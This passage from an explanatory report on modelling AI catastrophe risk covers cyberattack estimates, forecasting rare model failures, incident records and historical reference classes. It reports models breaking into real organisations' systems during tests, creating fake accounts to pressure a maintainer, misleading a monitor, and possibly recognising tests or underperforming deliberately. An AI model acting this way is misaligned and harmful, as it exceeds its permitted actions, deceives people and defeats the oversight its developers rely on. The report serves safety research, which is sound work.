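| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, each time arguing for a change towards the original estimate. The group concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one forewarned reviewer, and the paper shows his comments only on the altered estimates. If he also objected to many of the other nine, catching these three is weaker evidence that the process works. Someone who criticised six of the 12 at random would include all three about 9% of the time.

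The test also can't show that the original estimates were right, since the team and the reviewer may share mistaken beliefs. Every original rationale included a warning that its sources were weak. For the first step, the real and falsified rationales cited the same statistic, that 6% of one company's security alerts concerned suspicious scripts. Since this statistic can support both 50% and 85%, it does little to narrow the estimate.

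Small errors matter because the method multiplies many numbers. If the true probability of each of 12 steps is 95%, the attack succeeds 54% of the time. An expert who estimates 90% for every step will put the attack's chance of success at 28%. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the numbers in each simulated draw from the same expert, so the range of results reflects each expert's tendency to be more or less cautious. This does not help if all the experts err in the same direction.

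### Shared causes in the AI version

In AI misuse, the system's overall strength plays the role of contaminated fuel, because a system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Suppose analysts think a new system is equally likely to be strong, giving attackers an 80% chance of success at each of four steps, or weak, giving them 20%. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying that average across the four steps gives 6%. The correct chance of completing all four is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is 21%. Tying each estimate to a benchmark score reduces this error only to the extent that the score indicates how strong the system is.

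Murray and colleagues acknowledge several such simplifications, most of which make the risk look smaller than it is. The model treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although easier attacks should attract more people. It also omits the standard correction for unmodelled routes. The ranges cover uncertainty about the average outcome but not rare, enormous losses, so the method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks. An AI system that deliberately underperformed in tests would lower the estimates for every scenario.

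The model makes some predictions that others can check. One of the group's scenarios implies that ransomware attacks that both encrypt and steal data will increase substantially once AI systems solve nearly all of a benchmark called BountyBench. The group expects the increase to be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks to notice. If it did not appear, that would count against the model, whereas a forecast that risk will rise "significantly" is too vague to test in this way.

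### Why loss of control has no baseline

Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend from misuse to loss of control, since both consist of steps that lead to measurable harm. But they note that the baseline stage works differently for loss of control, because "there is no 'baseline'". People can attack computers without AI, and there is at least a small record of past attempts at biological misuse. But an AI system cannot escape human control in a world without AI, so the baseline risk is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero.

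An analyst must therefore estimate every step directly. Tests and incidents offer some evidence about a few steps, such as evading a monitor, but there is no historical frequency to check whether the final estimate is even roughly right. Cyberattacks do have such a record, so an analyst whose steps imply a million successful ransomware attacks a year knows that something is wrong.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six AI risks with a historical event. It compares cyberattacks to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly put 1,000 Iranian centrifuges out of use. It compares a sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, and a gradual one to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares before prices rebounded within half an hour. Stuxnet was itself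 a cyberattack, so analysts can count it when they estimate a base rate. The coup only resembles an AI takeover, in that a powerful group prepares in secret and acts faster than others can respond. The paper assigns no probabilities, and it is hard to see how the frequency of military coups could supply one for an AI takeover.

### Baselines that expire

A baseline drawn from past attacks assumes that future attacks will follow the same pattern, but cyberattacks change quickly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that most current risk models describe one likely attack on one assumed set of defences. But attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, and a single attack can last for weeks while the defenders respond.

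AI can change every factor in SaferAI's formula at once, so the total can change quickly. If attacks double every year, a forecaster who uses the average of the past five years as a base rate will underestimate next year's attacks by a factor of more than five.

The curve that converts benchmark scores to probabilities also stops being useful once the best AI systems solve nearly every task, because the benchmark can no longer distinguish a dangerous system from a more dangerous one. Analysts then need a harder benchmark and a new round of expert estimates. Murray and colleagues also warn that AI systems and attack statistics are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI capability.

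Newer data cannot simply replace the old baseline, because attackers now use AI. If a target faced 100 attacks a year before AI and faces 800 now, AI may have increased attacks up to eightfold. An analyst who used a recent year with 400 attacks as the baseline would find only a doubling. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become steadily harder to obtain. Analysts may then have to run trials that give AI to only some participants. The experts at the workshop generally agreed that a risk model needs updating whenever important evidence changes, such as when a much more capable AI system appears, and not just at fixed dates.

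### Imagined disasters and the Lucretius problem

A scenario model covers only the scenarios someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for advanced AI this is a more basic difficulty than missing probabilities. It warns of the *Lucretius problem*, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record. Taleb named it after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. Japan made this kind of mistake when it set its official maximum for earthquakes off Tohoku.

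Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but that have not happened, and those nobody has yet imagined. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise would gradually move events from the unimagined class to the imagined one.

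A US government programme already does a version of this for terrorism, asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The 2024 scenario specifies the street corner, the hour, the amount of explosive and the wind.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate what an analyst misses by skipping such exercises:

missed annual loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

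Here λ is the annual rate of the imagined events, ξ is their average cost, and π is the share of that risk that the analyst would have taken into account anyway. If the events occur once in 500 years and cost $100 billion on average, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If π is 20%, the analyst allows for $40 million of that and misses $160 million.

But λ and ξ in this formula are the underwriters' own estimates, so the result measures how far the analyst is from the underwriters, not from the truth. If the real rate is once in 5,000 years, the expected loss is $20 million a year, and the analyst who skipped the exercise is closer to the truth than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses and concede that imagined events offer "no reality check", but they assume that these errors average out to zero, which nobody can verify.

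### Whether underwriters' numbers add information

Underwriters do know something about the size of losses. An insurer has records of which buildings and workers it covers under the plume in Atlanta, so its answer includes facts the scenario's author lacked. In a similar exercise, insurers could estimate how much they would owe if an AI-assisted attack shut down a particular cloud provider for a week.

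They know much less about probability. The Atlanta exercise mainly covers losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers largely withdrew from terrorism cover, and Congress created the government programme in 2002 to fill the gap. Experience would also be slow to correct a bad estimate, because losses this rare may never occur during an underwriter's career.

The probability of a very detailed scenario is useful only as part of an estimate for a larger class of events. A bomb at one Atlanta street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, for example, is almost impossible. If an underwriter gives it one chance in a million, the risk for the class is one in 10,000 with 100 equally likely variants and one in 1,000 with 1,000 of them. The estimate therefore depends on the number of variants, which loss records don't provide.

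Carpenter and colleagues say that separating the two jobs also lets sceptical underwriters assign a low probability to a frightening story. This works only if the underwriters judge probabilities better than the writers do. To look for signs of that, organisers could give the same scenario to several groups that do not confer, mix in lesser events whose frequency is known, and change details that ought to matter, such as the number of people exposed. Agreement between the groups would not prove them right. But if their probabilities differed a hundredfold, or hardly changed when an important detail did, the numbers would add little to the story.

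The exercise can be worthwhile even without reliable probabilities, because a scenario may reveal a point where someone could stop the disaster. But publishing scenarios carries a risk. Carpenter and colleagues note that malicious people could learn from them, and that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined.

### Open questions from the 2026 workshop

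Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. A more detailed diagram can capture how factors depend on one another, but the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 pairs among ten. Most current models assume that factors are independent. Several participants doubted that more complex models were justified while the data remained so poor.

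Nobody has a test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough, so workshop participants suggested that many current methods may give only a lower limit on risk. A lower limit can help someone decide which defence to fund first, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release. Participants favoured running several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same defence as the most useful, much as the Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks as a danger without settling the probability of a meltdown.

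Opinions were divided over using language models in place of human experts. In SaferAI's tests, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, but that agreement doesn't show which group was right. The method is also circular, because AI systems would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. A more capable system might recognise the exercise and deliberately skew its answers.

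Validation remains the hardest problem. The catastrophes have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues report that AI near misses are poorly documented, so AI analysts lack the kind of evidence the NRC uses to correct its trees. Participants pointed to NASA's reporting system for aviation safety as a model, since an independent body could collect reports that companies hesitate to send to a regulator. They also want one organisation to build a risk model and another to audit it.

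Researchers can test some parts of a model with trials they already run, in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without AI. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before such trials begin. If it predicted that AI would raise the success rate at one step from 20% to 40%, and the rate with AI turned out to be 80%, the analysts would know which number to change. The trial would not test how they had combined the steps or whether they had left out a route.

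## Predicting rare AI failures from tests and incidents

AI developers can run a system thousands of times before release and count its failures, which nobody can do with a war or a pandemic. The failures that matter most may still be too rare to appear in these tests. If a language model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing one, while a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce about 1,000 such answers daily. Researchers have therefore tried to predict rare failures from the milder ones that tests reveal, and to learn from incidents outside the laboratory.

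### Extending a test of 1,000 queries

Most safety tests send each query to the model once and record whether the answer was harmful. If every answer is harmless, the test can't distinguish a model that would never fail from one that almost did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model generates its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions the next time. The researchers call the chance of a harmful output the query's *elicitation probability*, *p*.

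Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the task is to predict how high the highest will be once there are many more queries. The method first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with *p* but has no upper limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate. The next step is to fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

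log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Among *n* queries, the worst should score roughly what only one query in *n* exceeds. Setting S to 1/*n* gives that score:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints this last formula with the sign of *b* reversed.) Converting the score back into a probability gives the forecast. The line is the special case of the generalized Pareto curve in which ξ is zero, applied to scores instead of deaths.

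Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst has 1 in 1,000. Along a line through those two points, −log *p* falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability of the worst query is then 0.6% among 10,000 queries, 2% among 100,000 and 5% among a million.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated 100 to 1,000 of the queries as the test and up to 90,000 others as the deployment. They also gave a Claude model many sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its files elsewhere. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means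 the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the test scores, not just the ten highest.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
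| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line beat the bell curve every time, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. So the method usually works tolerably but sometimes fails badly. Forecasts improved with larger tests. Those that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

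The errors for misaligned choices are tiny partly because some cases were easy to predict, as the test had already found a probability above 50%. Excluding those cases raises the average error in the probability itself from 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act freely, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

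The researchers say they never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, because they needed to measure the true answer. A real deployment can be a million times larger than its test. They expect the line to remain accurate at that scale, provided the deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries.

### When the test misses a type of failure

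Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically when these forecasts go wrong. The procedure inherently tends to overestimate risk, and with ten scores this holds for deployments up to at least 10,000 times the size of the test. This fits the earlier results, in which Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time. Overestimating risk is also safer than underestimating it, because the developer repairs or delays a model that would have been fine.

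The dangerous exception is a rare type of query that the test misses. Suppose that 3 in 100,000 queries use an unusual trick that gets a harmful answer half the time, and that all other queries behave as in the earlier example. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 97% chance of including no dangerous queries (0.99997^1,000). The line fitted to the other queries then gives a forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will have a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer. But a deployment of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous query (1 − 0.99997^100,000), which would have a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer.

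Repeating the test helps little. Ten separate tests of 1,000 queries each would all miss the dangerous type 74% of the time, and their agreement would look like evidence of safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need a test of about 100,000 queries, as large as the deployment. The dangerous type is the AI version of a dragon king, an extreme event produced by its own mechanism.

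Schwarzer and Niekum ran small experiments on this problem. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it, and a few prompts were far more effective than the rest. In a simplified illustration, the line gave a 35% chance that the model would leak the password on the worst of about 2,000 prompts, while the true figure was 93%.

The researchers then trained models so that the line would fit better. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training cut it less than 20-fold. The first version of the training often made models more predictable by making many of their responses riskier, so the researchers had to block changes that increased risk. The result is promising for failures that developers already know about, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones, because the final test used new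 passwords with a kind of attack the model had already seen.

### Rare answers and small changes in wording

Directly measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 requires sampling tens of thousands of answers to the same query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. That calculation excludes every other way the model could give the same information.

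Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, found a cheaper way to measure it. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often, and collect answers from that version. They then correct for the alteration with a standard technique called importance sampling:

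p ≈ average of h × (chance that the original gives this answer ÷ chance that the unsafe version gives it)

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. An analyst who sampled 500 answers directly from the original model would see no harmful ones 95% of the time. In tests, the technique matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

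Their results from ordinary sampling show that one answer per query can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Wording mattered even more. The researchers had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one model, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, but the most effective rephrasing had a 19% chance. So the type of query that a test misses can be an ordinary question phrased differently.

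Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. Each original request had 25 rephrasings, so nearly all of the requests had versions in both groups, and almost nothing in the second group was of a new type. The technique itself can also miss failures, because it depends on the unsafe version of the model producing every kind of harm that the original model might. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders usually lack, and it relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. So far the researchers have applied it only to single exchanges, not to *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

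### What incident databases leave out

Incident reports describe failures in the world, so they are less artificial than tests. Several organisations collect them, but a database can include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company found these cases by searching old transcripts. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's database entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), mentions three organisations, but Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident that it missed in its first search.

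A company that never searches its transcripts for incidents adds none to the database, so it looks safer than one that does. This reporting bias can also change over time. If entries double in a year while use of AI triples, incidents per use appear to have fallen by a third. But if the share of incidents that become public also fell by a third, the true rate has not changed. Few databases could show whether the true rate changed, because they record neither how often people used the systems nor how many incidents stayed private.

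AI incidents could become rarer per use while the largest losses grow. If use grows 100-fold and incidents per use fall to a tenth, there will be ten times as many incidents. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, the largest loss in a typical year also grows about tenfold, and with an exponent of 0.7 it grows about 27-fold. This happens even if the mix of small and large incidents stays the same. Giving more capable systems more important work would push the largest losses up further. A falling rate of incidents per use is therefore weak evidence that the risk of a catastrophe is falling.

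Reporting bias also affects the distribution of incident sizes, as gaps in the eruption record do for eruptions. Journalists tend to ignore minor failures, while companies have reasons to keep some serious ones quiet. An analyst who fits a curve to the reported incidents can't tell from them alone which bias is stronger.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

The best-documented incidents of 2026 are useful mainly as near misses. In September Anthropic published an assessment of its four cases. All four occurred during exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such exercises, the company had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released products have.

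In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

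The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in an exercise where internet access was deliberately switched on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise across several models, and in ten of them the models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

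The table sets these events against steps that a loss of control might involve.

| Step | What happened in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Acting outside the limits of the task | Occurred in both sets of incidents |
| Entering real systems without permission | Occurred in all four of Anthropic's cases |
| Deceiving people outside the test | Occurred in the UK test, through fake accounts |
| Misleading a monitor | One type of monitor, tried afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning persuaded it |
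| Pursuing a goal beyond the assigned task | Anthropic found no evidence of this in its four cases |
| Coordinating with other copies | Anthropic found no evidence of this either |
| Escaping people's ability to stop it | Did not occur; UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovery |

Several steps that were hypothetical a few years ago have now occurred, and a forecaster who still gives them a tiny probability is ignoring evidence. But the later steps may have different causes. A model that recklessly pursues an assigned exercise has something in common with one that seeks power for itself, but the first behavior does not necessarily lead to the second. AI analysts have no agreed event tree like those reactor analysts use, so they can't calculate how close any of these events came to a catastrophe.

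The incidents also had shared causes, like those that disable several reactor safeguards at once. One outside partner had built all the exercises in which Anthropic's models got out. The models reasoned that the internet was simulated, which contributed to the attacks and, in the Mythos 5 case, would also have misled the monitor.

The base rate calculated from these cases depends heavily on the reference class. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs across the four incidents, or one in 69 million. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were among them, or one in 23,500. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. All three figures describe the same behaviour, but the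 highest is more than 50 million times the lowest. The lowest rate understates the risk if models will often be in the situation that produced the highest.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

A test measures how a model behaves in situations that look like tests. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate will be a tenth of the rate in real use, and the line through the highest scores will start too low. If it recognises every test, it will show no failures, and extrapolation cannot recover the true rate.

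The incidents of 2026 partly reversed the problem, since the models treated the real world as a test. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 really believed this. Clearer evidence that the situation was real changed the model's behaviour little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran similar experiments for UK AISI and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

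Better behavior in tests is just as hard to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from 80%. The drop could mean that training had improved their behavior or that they were better at recognizing an evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about which explanation is right. The distinction matters for forecasting because only an actual improvement in behavior would lower the risk in real use.

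### Failures that are not random draws

The method of Jones and colleagues treats the queries in use as random draws from the same pool as the test queries. Attackers don't choose queries at random, because someone who discovers a phrasing that works 19% of the time can send it repeatedly and tell others. In the earlier example, 3 in 100,000 queries were of the dangerous type. Once the phrasing is public, that share could rise a hundredfold within days, and a test from the previous week would not show the increase.

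A misaligned agent could make rare failures even harder to detect by choosing when to fail. Suppose a model would misuse its access only when it found a real opportunity and judged that nobody was watching. Testers who always watch would see no failures in 1,000 runs or in a billion. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs normally imply a failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only under conditions like those in the runs. A larger test can catch a rare failure that a smaller random test missed by chance, but not one that the agent avoids whenever it is observed.

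The 2026 incidents provide no evidence that a model did this deliberately. Anthropic reports that its models did not try to hide what they had done. But its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, because it had never run an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Developers can search for failures instead of sampling at random, for example by looking for the most effective attack or training a model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss real ones if developers look in the wrong place.

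### Safety that rests on limited ability

A forecast from tests also applies only to the model that was tested. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted nine of 43 runs (21%) in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised action. If those 43 runs are among the institute's 122, the other models together took unauthorised action in one of the remaining 79. A forecast based on the pooled rate of 8% would then have been far too high for most of the models and much too low for Mythos 5.

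Changes in a model's abilities can affect the risk of catastrophe even when its inclinations stay the same. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task in 10,000, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the next version makes attempts as often but each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk per task is 10,000 times higher, and a test that counted only attempts would not detect the increase.

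This makes the reason for a low estimate as important as the estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the danger from misalignment in the models it had covered up to July as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

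The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review's conclusion makes it harder to draw reassurance from the incident record. If models have caused no catastrophe because they were not able to, each further month without one is little evidence about models that are able to. A survival bound has a similar weakness when the hazard has barely begun to exist.

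Models' abilities are also changing quickly. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. So the main reason for thinking the risk was low in July is weakening and getting harder to check.

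A forecaster can repeat the tests for each new model, measuring separately what it can do and what it tends to do, but even that may not be enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

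## Species, inventions and nuclear weapons as reference classes for AI catastrophe

Tests and incidents involve only current AI systems, so some forecasters judge the danger from far more capable ones by looking at historical cases they might resemble, such as the spread of a dominant species or the invention of nuclear weapons. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected six such reference classes. He concluded that they support anything from a 1 in 10,000 to a 1 in 6 chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. His range for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control is 5% to 60%. He calls the survey rough and offers the figures as a starting point for forecasters to adjust.

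### Six classes turned into numbers

The table gives his results for the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives. They match the 2070 date only if such AI arrives almost immediately. If it arrived in 2040, only 30 of the 50 years would fall before 2070.

| Reference class | What stands in for human extinction | Range | Average | Average share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Extinction of other species | 0–67% | 6.7% | 6% |
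| Past inventions | Extinction caused by an invention that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| Product defects | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | Not estimated |
| Current AI systems | AI incidents that kill 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Extinction from asteroids, biological weapons and similar threats | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | Not estimated |
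| States and companies | Not estimated | – | – | 20% |

For products, the estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as a serious defect. Within 50 years of production, 58.5% of American car models had a recall, but only 8% had one for a fault that could kill. Freitas-Groff puts the chance that defective meat kills someone at about one in five billion. Stricter safety rules also lead to more recalls, so a country that became more careful would seem to have more dangerous products.

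For current AI systems, he fitted curves to a public database of AI incidents. By his most reasonable count, AI systems killed people in fewer than ten incidents. None of the curves passed a test of fit. A normal distribution gave no chance of 8 billion deaths, while the heaviest-tailed curve gave about 1 in 10,000 a year. That would be 0.5% over 50 years, so the 0.1% in the table appears to be a ten-year figure. He considers this class uninformative about extinction.

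The reference class of known extinction threats produces the lowest estimates. The highest of these comes from extending Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism curve to 8 billion deaths. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the risk from AI, because a system that pursues goals is more likely to kill everyone than an accident is.

His estimates for resources are higher, but they do not measure the chance that people lose control. For states and companies, he uses figures such as US government spending (44% of GDP) and the share of people who are citizens of some state (99.9%). For current AI, he projects how much work machines will do, though people might still direct much of it. For inventions, he uses the chance that a major one transforms the world. Averaging these treats a certainty that AI runs a fifth of the economy as equivalent to a one in five chance that it runs everything,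 although only the second resembles a takeover. At least one of the averages must also be wrong, because the 30.5% average for AI's share of the economy is below the lowest estimate in its class, 34.3%.

Freitas-Groff gives two central estimates of extinction risk, which combine the same reference classes in different ways. The 4% estimate is an ordinary weighted average, while the 0.03% estimate is a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, so small values pull it down much further. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 0.1%.

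If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right one, the ordinary average is correct. The answer then depends mostly on the classes with the highest numbers. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, which has the highest average.

### Counting threatening inventions

AI fits most naturally among past inventions. None of these has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff has to estimate a rate from zero events. He uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, as in the earlier estimate for nuclear war. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

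0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2)

He counts threatening inventions in three ways. He publishes only the resulting estimates, but the counts can be calculated from the formula. The last column gives the risk per invention at which the chance of no extinctions so far would have been only 1%.

| What he counts | Implied number | Estimated risk | Risk that leaves a 1% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
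| Past inventions likely to have seemed threatening, judging by the share of today's emerging technologies that do | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Individual threatening inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |

The history is the same in every row. Two analysts could agree on the historical facts and still produce estimates that differ tenfold, because one counts explosives as a single category and the other counts each new explosive separately. Including more inventions lowers the estimate further, and a list of 1,000 would give 0.05%.

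A longer list is reassuring only if the inventions on it could have caused extinction. If only two of the 81 could have killed everyone, surviving the other 79 is no evidence of safety, and the estimated risk based on those two is 17%.

With so few relevant cases, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. When *n* is zero, the formula gives 50%, so it assumes the first threatening invention had an even chance of ending humanity. Freitas-Groff therefore suggests treating the results as something like upper limits. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, the estimated risk starts at 0.1% and barely falls even after 81 inventions, so the choice of what to count would hardly matter.

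The estimated risk from an individual invention is 0.54% in its first ten years and 0.61% in its first 50. The second figure is higher because it is based on fewer inventions, not because the danger grows with time. The formula implies 91 inventions for the shorter period and 81 for the longer one, presumably because ten of them are less than 50 years old.

### What the extinction of large animals shows

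The species class contains the highest estimates of extinction. Between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, half of all large animal species (megafauna) died out after humans arrived. The share is 67% for genera, which are groups of related species.

Freitas-Groff also asks what a typical intelligent species does to others. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so he divides 50% by eight to get 6.25%. Dividing by all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He then gives equal weight to two assumptions about speed. If superhuman AI acts as slowly as a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in 50 years. If its speed depends on how much computation it performs, 50 years would be long enough for the full effect.

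The division gives an estimate for an average ape or primate, whereas the worry about AI concerns a system more capable than any of them. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the one species with a terrible record is also probably the most intelligent, which could mean that superhuman AI is more dangerous still. But he also cites an observation by Joe Carlsmith, who has written on AI risk. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence alone evidently does not give one species power over another.

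Both approaches rely on a class with only one clear case. Many species of megafauna died out, but humans were the arriving species in each place, so the extinctions are no more independent than the three meltdowns at Fukushima. The estimate also depends on which species are counted as potential victims. Among mammals of all sizes, 16% of species are projected to go extinct over the next 100 years. When people introduced predatory mammals to islands, each predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect. Humans breed slowly, as megafauna did, but they number more than 8 billion and live on every continent.

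The analogy is more useful for showing how a catastrophe could happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans have cleverer brains. When people drive a species extinct, it is usually a side effect of hunting it for food or clearing its habitat for farms. An AI system that needed land or energy could likewise harm people without malice.

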